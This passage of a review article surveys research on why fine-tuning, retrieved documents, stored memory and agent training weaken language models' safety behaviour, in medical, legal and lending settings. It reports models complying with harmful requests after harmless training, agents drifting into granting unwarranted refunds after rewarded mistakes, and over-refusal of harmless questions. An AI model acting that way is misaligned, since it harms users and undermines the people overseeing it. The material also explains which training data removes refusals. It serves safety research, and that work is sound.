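The starting model cited sex, religion or similar characteristics in two answers out of three, so fully restoring its behaviour would still have left a lender with that rate. Comparing a model before and after training shows the effect of training, but a lender also needs to decide what rate is acceptable.

### Gains on some tests, losses on others

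A single credit model could be an exception. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same kind of divergence in 100 models. The sample included widely used medical and legal models that other people had fine-tuned, and controlled adaptations of open models alongside the originals. The researchers ran general and domain-specific safety tests.

Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in safety that varied from model to model. Models often improved on some tests while getting worse on others. Khan and colleagues therefore conclude that a safety evaluation of the starting model can't replace an evaluation of the adapted one, at least in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

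These results are compatible with SafeTune's earlier table, even though refusal almost always fell there. The table shows averages from a single training recipe, so it could hide a gain on one test set if refusal fell on the others. Published medical and legal models come from many teams with different recipes, and some of those teams may have added safety training. SafeTune's table is therefore the better guide to how a plain LoRA run affects general refusal. The 100-model study is closer to what an organisation will get if it downloads a specialised model that someone else made.

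A model's general safety can look quite different under different tests. When Chhabra and colleagues put 100 general harmful requests directly to a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, it refused them all. An automated search for wording that gets past refusals succeeded 31% of the time. Without the same figure for the original model, it is unclear how much of that weakness came from the medical training. Such disagreements between tests may reflect real differences in behaviour, poor tests, or both, and the same question arises in auditing.

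### Medical models and their general counterparts

Medical training might plausibly make a model safer in medicine. For example, training on what a ventilator does should help a model identify why nobody should adjust one without permission.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tests models that control a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received a description of the room, which held three patients, a nurse, a visitor and equipment, and a list of 11 actions the robot could take. It then received a harmful instruction and had to either decline or reply with a structured command. The 270 instructions covered nine kinds of misconduct, such as showing a patient's records on the room's television, giving one patient another's medication and ignoring an emergency alarm.

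OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged every response against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate, which is the share of responses that broke at least one principle, averaged 54.4% across 72 models. Models were less likely to refuse instructions that sounded plausible, such as changing a device's settings or delaying an emergency response, than openly destructive ones.

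Fourteen of the 72 models were medical, and Nakao and Takemoto paired each with its general counterpart. They came from the UltraMedical, Med42, OpenBioLLM, Aloe, Meditron3 and MedGemma families. Seven were safer than their counterparts. The mean difference in violation rate was −0.034, or 3.4 percentage points (p = 0.451). If medical training made no difference on average, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 45% of the time.

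That result is no evidence that medical training improves safety, but it doesn't show that the training is harmless either. An average near zero can come from 14 models that barely changed or from large gains and losses that cancel out, and 14 pairs are too few to detect a modest effect. Among the open models, size and release date mattered most. Closed models had a median violation rate of 23.7%, compared with 72.8% for open ones. A hospital's choice of starting model may well matter more for safety than whether that model has been trained on medical text.

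A model's result on one medical safety test can be a poor predictor of its result on another. UltraMedical did better than its general counterpart in the robot study. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) presents a text-based test of 1,100 high-risk medical questions on subjects including poisoning, anaesthesia and drug misuse. On this test, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers 1.6% of the time, while the UltraMedical model built on it did so 61.2% of the time. A different medical fine-tune of the same Llama model gave unsafe answers only 4.8% of the time.

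Two medical models built from the same original model ended up more than 56 points apart, and one of them looked either safer or far more dangerous than the original, depending on the test. The tests differ in what a model can produce. The text questions let it explain a dangerous procedure in detail, which training on medical answers may encourage, while the robot has only 11 actions. A model that had become worse at writing robot commands might also break fewer rules without having become more careful. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote all 270 instructions as harmless ones to detect models that refuse everything, but this check may not detect models that write commands badly.

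*JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical ethics in Japanese conversations with several turns, found that specialised medical models scored lower than general models of similar size on both safety and helpfulness. The paper suggests that medical training may have weakened the models' earlier safety training or fitted them too closely to a narrow set of tasks. But comparing models of similar size is weaker evidence than comparing each medical model with the model it was trained from. If the medical models started from older or less carefully trained assistants, they could score worse even if medical training did no damage.

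Medical training can also affect honesty and bias, which refusal tests don't measure. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), which proposes a way to choose training examples, includes models trained to do well on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Their exam results improved, but their scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, fell with every existing method of choosing examples that the researchers tried. Scores on a test of social bias fell with two of those methods, one of them random selection. In another of the paper's settings, however, fine-tuning improved the behaviour the researchers were monitoring.

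### Clinical judgement when the patient is unreliable

None of these tests covers a patient who asks for nothing improper but tells a muddled story. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven models 240 clinical cases, each as a tidy summary and as an altered version. To make the altered version, they added irrelevant detail, slang or strong emotion, scrambled the order of events, had the patient contradict the clinical findings, or changed the patient's demographic details, depending on the case.

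Two of the seven models were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and a version of it fine-tuned on medical text. With the tidy summaries, all seven models did about equally well at picking out relevant information, finding between 92.5% and 95.0% of it on average.

Shen and colleagues measured how often a model reversed a correct judgement about a clinical case when given a version with contradictory information. In one such version, the patient denies drinking, although blood tests point to liver damage from alcohol. Qwen3-8B reversed 27.3% of its correct judgements, while its medical version reversed half (14 of 28). When the task was to recognise the most urgent clinical problem, the reversal rate was 21.1% for Qwen3-8B and 29.4% for the medical version.

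A model's clinical assessment should stay the same when the patient's demographic details change. The medical version scored 0.675 for this consistency, the lowest of the seven models, while the best two scored 0.900. It also came last at extracting information from noisy stories, with an index of 0.64 against 4.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The index also rewards short answers with nothing irrelevant in them, so a long-winded model would lose points even if it missed nothing, and the gap between the two scores doesn't show how much less information the medical version found.

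Shen and colleagues say that medical fine-tuning systematically damaged the model's stability and fairness, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one pair of models and 40 cases of each kind. Their p-value of 0.00049 for the reversals in the medical version comes from comparing its answers to the tidy cases with its answers to the contradictory ones, not from comparing it with the original model. With around 30 usable cases for each model, some of the gap between the two models could be chance. However, the gap was in the same direction on every safety measure they used, so chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern.

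The original models had this weakness too. GPT-5 reversed 27.3% of its correct judgements when patients contradicted the evidence, compared with 5.9% for a model from DeepSeek. Shen and colleagues suspect that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it too ready to believe patients. If they are right, some of the training a developer gives an assistant before release can make it less safe in a clinic, and a hospital that exactly restored the original model's behaviour would also restore this weakness.

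A low reversal rate can also be misleading. A compressed version of another Qwen model changed only 5.3% of its correct judgements when contradicted, but it extracted very little information from noisy or emotional stories. Shen and colleagues attributed the low rate to the model missing most of what the patient had said. Organisations often compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, so a hospital could see the same effect in a model that had no medical training.

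### Legal models

After legal training, the models that Seth and colleagues tested refused far fewer of the requests that any assistant should decline. This result does not show whether the models became better or worse at handling legal matters safely.

*Walking a Tightrope* (Hung, Ben Rim and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure both domain performance and safety, but it had problems with its measures. The team fine-tuned two small open assistants, GPT4All-J and GPT4All-MPT, on about 13,000 legal examples, roughly 10,000 of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit. They then had the models summarise bills, identify what a court had decided, and answer questions from a legal question-and-answer site. They scored the results with two automatic safety tools, Detoxify and SafetyKit, which check for problems such as offensive language and agreement with offensive statements.

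Legal training left the safety scores of GPT4All-J and GPT4All-MPT unchanged to three decimal places on all three legal tasks, and every score was at least 0.995 out of 1. The content of their answers did change. On one measure of factual agreement with a reference answer, GPT4All-J improved from 0.369 to 0.487 at summarising bills but fell from 0.472 to 0.403 on the legal questions, while GPT4All-MPT improved on both. After the training, GPT4All-J might therefore have given a worse but equally polite answer to a question about a tenancy dispute.

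Hung and colleagues concluded that the safety tools could not measure whether a response was safe in a legal or medical setting. The factual scores also had problems. The reply "Yes, No, Maybe" scored highly on one task because it contained part of the correct answer. Both models are long obsolete, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The mismatch between polite language and sound advice still matters to anyone relying on a general safety score.

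Chhabra and colleagues found few standard safety tests for law and finance, so they built their own. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generate 2,000 candidate prompts for each field, then filtered and labelled them by hand, keeping 201 for law and 142 for finance. These prompts are closer to the work of a law firm or bank than questions about explosives are. But the scoring still depends on whether the model refuses, so a legal assistant that declined every improper request would get a perfect score even if it routinely told clients the wrong deadline for an appeal.

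## Why harmless training data weakens refusal

A file of loan decisions or booking messages contains no examples of helping someone write malware, and the training objective doesn't reward refusing less. If a model starts answering malware requests after training on the file, the change must be a side effect. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and some could hold for the same model at different stages of training. These explanations suggest different precautions, such as slowing the first updates or screening the training examples.

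### Forgetting

Training a neural network on a new task can make it worse at tasks it learned earlier. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. On this view, refusal weakens because the model learned it earlier and the new training does not reinforce it.

Refusal can fade much faster than other skills, although on this account they should fade at roughly the same pace. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs. Unsafe answers to the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. That loss is substantial, since guessing would score about 25%, but it is much smaller than the loss of refusal. The researchers also taught a copy of the model to answer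 science questions before training it on the same 100 examples. Its accuracy on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, so even a newly taught skill held up better than refusal.

Forgetting better explains why refusal weakens after longer training. After 5,000 examples, the model scored 28.0% on MMLU, barely above guessing, and 71.2% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe.

Lost knowledge should also be slow to relearn. Yet after the 100-example run, ten safety examples brought the unsafe answers down to zero. Ten examples can hardly teach a model which of 330 requests are dangerous, so it could probably still tell. (A model that had started refusing everything would also score zero, and multiple-choice tests might not reveal that.)

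### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7b-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such openings also make the pretrained version of the model much less likely to comply. It gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had learned in pretraining that text starting with an apology seldom continues with instructions.

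Safety training can therefore appear to succeed by changing little more than the first few tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues compared the chat model with the pretrained one token by token on harmful answers, the two differed far more at the start than later on. The usual training methods do little to change the later tokens. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. RLHF scores only the answers the model produces, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, few bad continuations remain to penalise.

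Harmless data could weaken refusal by changing how the model begins its replies. A released assistant has learned to begin ordinary replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but a customer's examples usually start with the answer itself. A hospital's handover note, for example, might start with a bed number. The model gives such openings a low probability, so the first tokens have the highest loss and cause the largest weight changes. Qi and colleagues suggest that these changes also disrupt refusals, which depend on the same first tokens.

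When Llama-2-7b-Chat was trained on two harmless datasets, nearly nine tenths of the increase in its harmfulness rate across them came in the first ten updates. The rate was 1.5% before training. Training on examples that turn questions into database queries raised it to 13.6% after ten updates and 14.9% after more than 600. Training on summaries of chat conversations raised it to 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% by the end.

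In a further test, penalising changes to the first five tokens kept the rate at 3.2% on both datasets, compared with 15.4% and 23.4% for ordinary training. But raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, which gives no token special protection, worked nearly as well on its own, at 3.3% and 3.8%. So for harmless data, the experiment is good evidence that oversized early updates reduce refusal, but weaker evidence that they do so by changing the opening words.

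*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense, though their internal recognition of harm seems to go deeper than their behaviour. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at different points in an answer. The model's internal state at the marker separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so better when the marker came later. Opening words also don't explain why a lending assistant would cite applicants' religion more often, because the starting model rarely refused those prompts.

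### Training examples that resemble harmful ones

If two examples move the weights in similar directions, training on one makes the model more likely to produce the other, even if their subjects have nothing in common. Training on a harmless example could therefore make a harmful answer more likely.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, ranked the harmless examples in Alpaca and Dolly by how closely they resembled harmful ones inside Llama-2-7b-Chat. After training on 100 high-ranking Alpaca examples, the model fully complied with up to 71% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the high-ranking examples were lists or mathematics problems.

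Mathematics is not a risky subject in general. In SafeTune's experiments, it did less damage than general instructions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with LoRA on 100 school mathematics problems. A judge then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.24 to 3.63 for Qwen3-1.7B and stayed at about 1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Resemblance depends on how a particular model represents the examples, so nobody can judge it from their subject or format.

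How resemblance is measured matters too. When He and colleagues used one of their simpler measures, the Alpaca examples least like harmful ones did slightly more damage than the most similar ones (53.1% against 46.6%). They suspected that the measure missed another factor, and a refined version put the examples in the expected order. Guo and colleagues later trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples that ranked low for resemblance, and it still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of the requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. Resemblance seems to affect how much refusal a model loses, but avoiding similar examples doesn't prevent the loss.

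*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* proposes another form of the similarity explanation, based on how closely the customer's data resembles the developer's safety data. A model whose safety training covered a narrow range of examples might lose what it learned when a customer trains it on similar material. To test this, the researchers built assistants from pretrained Llama-2 models, using safety examples that were very similar to a later task, very different from it, or chosen at random.

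The largest gap on harmless data appeared when a 13-billion-parameter model trained on chat summaries after its safety training. It gave harmful answers to 80.3% of requests when its 5,000 safety examples were similar to the summaries and 70.0% when they were different. Some of that gap may have existed before any customer training, when models with similar safety data already averaged 16.7% and those with different data 10.3%. In a few other runs, random safety data did worse than similar data. The amount of safety data made a bigger difference than its similarity, as the rate after the summaries was 53.3% with all of the roughly 7,800 examples.

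Similarity is also hard for a customer to act on, since the developer's safety data is usually not available for comparison.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, look at how the starting model would have responded to each training request. When a training example answers a harmless request that the starting model would have refused, the model learns to replace a refusal with an answer. This change can extend to harmful requests, though it did not always do so in their experiments. Training on ordinary Alpaca examples, whose requests the starting model seldom refuses, barely changed the safety of the three models they tested.

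A hospital could plausibly run into this problem if its examples include many questions about toxic doses that the starting model refuses unnecessarily. Training on them fixes that fault but also teaches the model to answer where it used to decline. This can't be the whole explanation, because 100 ordinary Alpaca examples were enough to cause a collapse in Guo and colleagues' experiment. That run updated all the weights, while the *Safety Offset Learning* experiments appear to have used LoRA, which may explain much of the disagreement.

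### A small set of sensitive weight directions

A model's weights can change in as many independent directions as there are weights, and safety may depend on only a few of those directions. Springer and colleagues cite a pruning experiment from 2024 in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% had little effect. They then ask why training on an unrelated task would disturb such a small part of the model.

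Springer and colleagues begin by measuring safety as u, the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses to harmful requests. Δu is the amount by which u falls when the weights change by Δθ. They assume that the starting model already responds ideally, although they add that weaker assumptions would do. Under this assumption, Δu equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the starting and adapted models' responses, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

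This divergence is zero when the weights haven't changed, and it can never be negative. The starting point is therefore the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero. Close to the bottom, the curvature of the valley determines how fast the divergence grows:

Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix. It has a row and a column for every weight, and it measures how much small changes in the weights alter the model's responses to harmful requests. The formula's error grows with the cube of the size of the change, so the formula is accurate only for small changes.

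The matrix is easier to understand along its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions whose effects add up. If the update moves the weights a distance cⱼ along direction j, and λⱼ is the sensitivity in that direction, then Δu ≈ ½ Σ λⱼcⱼ². A move of 0.1 increases u by about 0.5 in a direction with sensitivity 100, but only by about 0.00005 in a direction with sensitivity 0.01.

If an update pointed in a random direction, each of the n directions would receive on average 1/n of its squared length, and d sensitive directions together would receive d/n. For a model with 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, the expected share is 1,000 / 8,000,000,000, or 1 in 8 million. Such updates would hardly ever damage safety. Fine-tuning often does, so real updates can't be random with respect to the sensitive directions.

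### How curvature could bend training towards them

The task's gradient may point partly along the sensitive directions from the start. The weights then move along those directions in proportion to the training time t, and the damage grows as t². Springer and colleagues are more interested in tasks whose gradient has almost no component along those directions at first.

A made-up model with two weights, x and y, shows how the damage can happen anyway. Refusal depends only on y. Both weights start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is x + 0.1xy. At first, the slope of the loss is 1 for x and zero for y, so training lowers x without changing y. But the slope for y is 0.1x, so y starts to move as soon as x does. After time t, x is about −t and y is rising at a rate of about 0.1t, so y has risen by about 0.05t². If the sensitivity to y is 100, the damage is ½ × 100 × (0.05t²)², or 0.125t⁴. Doubling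 the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16.

For a real model, Springer and colleagues treat training as a smooth path that always follows the steepest descent. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Early in training,

Δθ(t) ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

The first term describes how the task initially moves the weights, and the second describes how their path curves. Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, Hg may have one.

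The theorem needs three conditions, which Springer and colleagues together call the Alignment Instability Condition. Low-rank sensitivity means that d directions each have a sensitivity of at least λ, and the sensitivities of all other directions sum to at most a small number ε. Initial orthogonality means that the part of g in the sensitive directions has length at most ε. Curvature coupling means that the part of Hg in those directions, weighted by their sensitivity, has length at least γ.

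Under these conditions, the movement in the sensitive directions, weighted in the same way, is at least ½γt² − εt, minus a term of order t³. The damage is at least half the square of that movement. If ε is negligible, this lower bound is about γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

This is a lower bound, so the guaranteed minimum damage grows 16-fold, but the actual damage may grow differently. The bound holds only up to some unspecified early time, and if ε isn't negligible, it gives no information until t exceeds roughly 2ε/γ. The damage that Springer and colleagues call structurally inevitable is inevitable only for a model and task that meet all three conditions.

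### Testing the theory

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. To check for low-rank sensitivity, they estimated F separately for each block of weights from 100 safe responses and found that a few directions dominated. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 directions with any sensitivity. Guo and colleagues made a more informative comparison between refusal and science questions, using 100 examples of each. The leading direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusal and 27% for science.

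Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned their two models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each, using the Fisher formula with the actual weight changes. When they updated all the weights, the ordinary harmless datasets scored clearly lower than the openly harmful one. Two datasets of bad medical and financial advice scored about as high as the harmful one. The exception was the set of high-ranking examples from the Alpaca study, which scored like harmless data but made the models much more harmful. With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harm, which is a serious gap because most people who modify models use LoRA.

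The score also requires the weight changes from a finished training run, so nobody can use it as a warning before training. Springer and colleagues did not measure how damage grows over time, or the curvature coupling, which would take too much computation. The t⁴ result therefore follows mathematically from conditions that nobody has shown to hold together in a real model.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the safety of Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. The model's safety score slipped from about 5 to 4 at first and then dropped below 1. A t⁴ curve would have the same slow start and steep fall. But the weights moved quickly at first and then more slowly in the direction that training on harmful data would take them. In Springer and colleagues' curvature theory, movement in the sensitive directions should start slowly and speed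 up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that a model tolerates some drift and fails once it leaves a safe region. The result fits this idea better, but it doesn't rule out the curvature theory, because the direction they measured may differ from the theory's sensitive directions.

In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, most of the damage had occurred by the tenth update. Growth as t⁴ from the tenth update to the 600th would multiply the damage about 13 million times, which is impossible for a rate capped at 100%. The t⁴ growth could therefore have lasted for only a handful of updates. The gradual increase in learning rate is a bigger problem for the theory. It shortened the total training time by about 1%, so a smooth path of steepest descent would have ended in almost the same place. Yet the harmfulness rate after training on the chat summaries fell from 23.4% to 3.8%. Much of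 the damage in that run must have come from large, abrupt steps, which the smooth-path theory leaves out.

Harmfulness sometimes falls as training continues, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo between the first and fifth epochs. Wang, Hu and colleagues also saw partial recovery later in some runs. These results don't contradict a bound that covers only early training. The two kinds of evidence also measure different things. A model that starts producing nonsense gives few harmful answers, but it also assigns a very low probability to the ideal refusal, so Δu can keep growing while the harmfulness rate falls.

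To test directly whether the damage grows 16-fold when the training time doubles, one could train at a small learning rate and measure the probability of refusals after each of the first few dozen updates.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

If safety depended on a separate set of directions in weight space, someone adapting the model could in principle prevent training from changing the weights along them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the main directions of the difference as candidates.

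They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful examples and kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate directions. This generally preserved more of the gain in mathematics than keeping the same amount of random directions, but it also preserved more of the harm. They also trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples and removed the candidate directions from the update. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing these directions reduced harmfulness no faster than removing random ones, and it reduced mathematical ability more.

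They conclude that the candidate directions are ones in which any training has a strong effect, and that safety is entangled with general learning. This is compatible with low-rank sensitivity, because a few directions can matter greatly for refusal without mattering only for refusal. (The candidates also come from differences in weights, not from the Fisher matrix, so they may not be the directions that Springer and colleagues have in mind.)

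Initial orthogonality is harder to reconcile with the result. If the same directions matter for refusal and for mathematics, training on mathematics should move the weights along them from the first update, and the damage would begin as t² instead of t⁴. But Ponkshe and colleagues found that updates had no more of their squared length in the candidate directions than in random ones, so their experiments don't settle whether the condition holds.

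Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations for harmful and harmless prompts and found no separate region for harmful ones. This can be consistent with evidence for a refusal direction, a direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and influences refusal. Two sets of activations can share most of their main directions and still differ clearly along one. It also matters where the activations are measured. They recorded them at the last token the model had generated, whereas *Any-Depth Alignment* reports a much clearer signal at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

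### The link between recognising harm and refusing

Guo and colleagues argue that safety training teaches a model to connect its existing representations of harmful subjects to refusal. On their account, later training on harmless data disrupts this connection but leaves the model's ability to recognise harm mostly intact.

To look for this, they decoded the model's internal state after each layer as if it were the final one, and compared the scores of typical refusal and compliance words. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra safety training, refusal words began to score higher than compliance words in the late layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and reached a higher level.

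They also copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one while both processed the same request. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the lead for refusal words. A high figure is expected here, because that state almost completely determines the next word. Copying states from earlier layers had a smaller effect, which suggests that the fine-tuned model's late layers can turn even a safe internal state into a compliant answer.

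The Fisher measurements are consistent with this. After training on the 100 examples, the highest sensitivity in one part of the final layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusal and 1.2-fold for science questions. However, Guo and colleagues found that safety training had earlier lowered this sensitivity about a hundredfold across most layers, while Springer and colleagues describe safety as lying in sharply curved directions. Both could be right, because sensitivity can be low overall but concentrated in a few directions. Still, Guo and colleagues' measurements make the released model look less fragile than Springer and colleagues' description does.

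The routing explanation accounts for the quick recovery after ten safety examples, since repairing a connection takes less training than relearning which requests are dangerous. It also fits the effect of a reply's opening words. When the researchers started the fine-tuned model's replies with a refusal phrase, unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. In a version that had received much less extra safety training, the same phrase reduced them only from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the opening words don't always determine the rest of the answer.

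Of the explanations here, routing best fits the sudden loss of refusal after a short, aggressive training run, though it is less clear that it describes a typical customer's project. The collapse to 75.4% came after training updated all the weights. When Guo and colleagues trained the same model on the same 100 examples with LoRA, it gave unsafe answers to only 2.4% of the requests, fewer than before training. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure was 44.8%, and they attribute damage at that scale to drift that builds up over training, along with some forgetting. They studied only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and both collapsed when all their weights changed. Routing therefore doesn't yet explain why the same code examples removed most of the refusals from Llama-3.2-3B in SafeTune's experiments but almost none from Qwen3-4B.

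## Retrieval, stored memory and agent training

The explanations so far all involve changing the model's weights, but many organisations never do this. They instead connect a released model to documents, tools or a memory. The developer's safety tests may no longer apply, although organisations may assume they do, because a model's answer depends on its whole input and most safety training and testing uses plain chat requests. An assistant that declines a question in a chat window may answer it when the input also contains five documents. It may also decline a request in words and then carry it out with a tool.

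The retrieval and memory experiments below left the model's weights unchanged, so the changes in behaviour came from context alone. Training on agent tasks, self-training and fine-tuning guard models all change the weights.

### Retrieved documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. (RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual technical name for retrieval.) Each model answered once without documents and once with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia, which it was supposed to treat as its only source. A classifier labelled the answers. Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with documents, with large increases in unsafe answers. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six models.

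| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Only 5.3% of the searches returned a document containing a harmful answer. As a result, 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed safe documents, and removing harmful documents from the collection would not have prevented them. The last column partly reflects the choice of questions, because questions about malware returned most of the unsafe documents.

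An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents. Some models put harmless information to harmful use; one turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. Others added dangerous details from their own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect, but did not test directly, that safety training did not cover summarising relevant text, so the model treats the subject as acceptable and tries to be helpful. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, which could explain part of the increase in unsafe answers. But that difference can't explain why unsafe answers became more common as the number of documents grew.

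Gemma-7B's good result is misleading. It declined 22.2% of harmless questions even though the documents contained the answer, so it seems to have been bad at using documents rather than careful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless questions well and stayed safe. Apart from Gemma, the models ranked roughly the same on safety with and without documents, so the choice of starting model matters here too.

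All eleven models are now old, and the list of harmful questions includes requests for legal and financial advice, which a law firm's assistant might properly answer from a collection of statutes. The figures are therefore more useful as evidence that retrieval can weaken refusal than as a prediction of how a particular system will behave.

Newer systems often let the model decide whether to fetch a page. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant page. After fetching the page, the models gave harmful answers 74.5% of the time on average. That is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose the pages most supportive of each harmful request. Mistral-7B fetched the page for 7.8% of the requests, but it answered most of the others harmfully from its own knowledge. A test that counted only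 answers based on fetched pages would have put its harm rate at 7.8% instead of 67.2%.

### Stored memory

An agent's notes from earlier jobs reach the model the same way retrieved documents do. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself "misevolution". They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software repairs for three rounds and write down the strategies that helped. The agent's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% without these notes to 54.4% with them, and the share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself raised refusals to only 66.9%.

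An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short work histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which an action had earned good feedback but was wrong for the new case. Several leading models took the wrong action more than 60% of the time, and none did so without the history. Because the researchers designed the histories to elicit the wrong action, the figure measures how susceptible the models are, not how often they would make such mistakes at work. In a simulated service desk, an agent behaved safely for dozens of rounds, then gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. By round 60 it was giving refunds much too freely. This was a single run with ten test requests, but it illustrates how one rewarded mistake could change an agent that had passed its tests.

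Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a similar but smaller effect in seven models whose memories came only from harmless tasks. Memory raised the share of harmful tasks that the agents completed for every model on all three test sets, by about 2 to 14 percentage points. To check whether longer inputs caused the increase, they replaced the memories with the same amount of extra instructions. A browser agent using GPT-4o completed 37% of harmful tasks without memory, 51% with it and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the memories therefore caused at least most of the increase.

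Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories described how to complete a task, and none showed when to stop. But in some cases the memory had only helped the agent format its commands correctly, so the agent may have been just as willing before but unable to finish. These made up 39% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks. Adding memories of refused tasks kept harmful completions down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also reports that harmful answers fell sharply when the researchers removed a memory that had developed badly.

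A memory can improve safety if it records the right things. In *SafeCoEvo* (2026), Cheng, Hu and colleagues kept the agent's model fixed but updated its memory, safety instructions and permission rules after each of 1,024 tasks. The agent had unsafe outcomes in 18.0% of tasks, compared with 28.4% for a version whose instructions and rules never changed, and its task success rate was 75.2% rather than 43.8%. The system received feedback after each task on whether the outcome had been safe. An ordinary service desk would more likely collect customer ratings, which reward an agent for granting refunds.

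### Workflows and tools that agents build

Some agent systems also change their own workflows. Shao and colleagues let one optimise its workflow for coding problems, starting from a single call to the model. The final workflow generated three solutions and selected the best. Refusals of malicious coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the model's weights and safety instructions had not changed. The selection step tended to pick the more detailed solution, which for a malicious request was often the more harmful one. Generating three solutions may also have contributed, because all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time if each had an independent 36.3% chance of being one. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, but any step that selects answers over refusals will lower the refusal rate.

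Agents that write and store their own tools can carry a flaw from one task to the next. Shao and colleagues gave eight models pairs of similar tasks, with a security risk in the second task of each pair. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely, either because the tool from the first task was vulnerable or because they used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

### Training on agent tasks

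Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on harmless demonstrations of web navigation or of solving tasks by writing code. They tested the models on harmless and harmful tasks before and after training.

| Model and type of task | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
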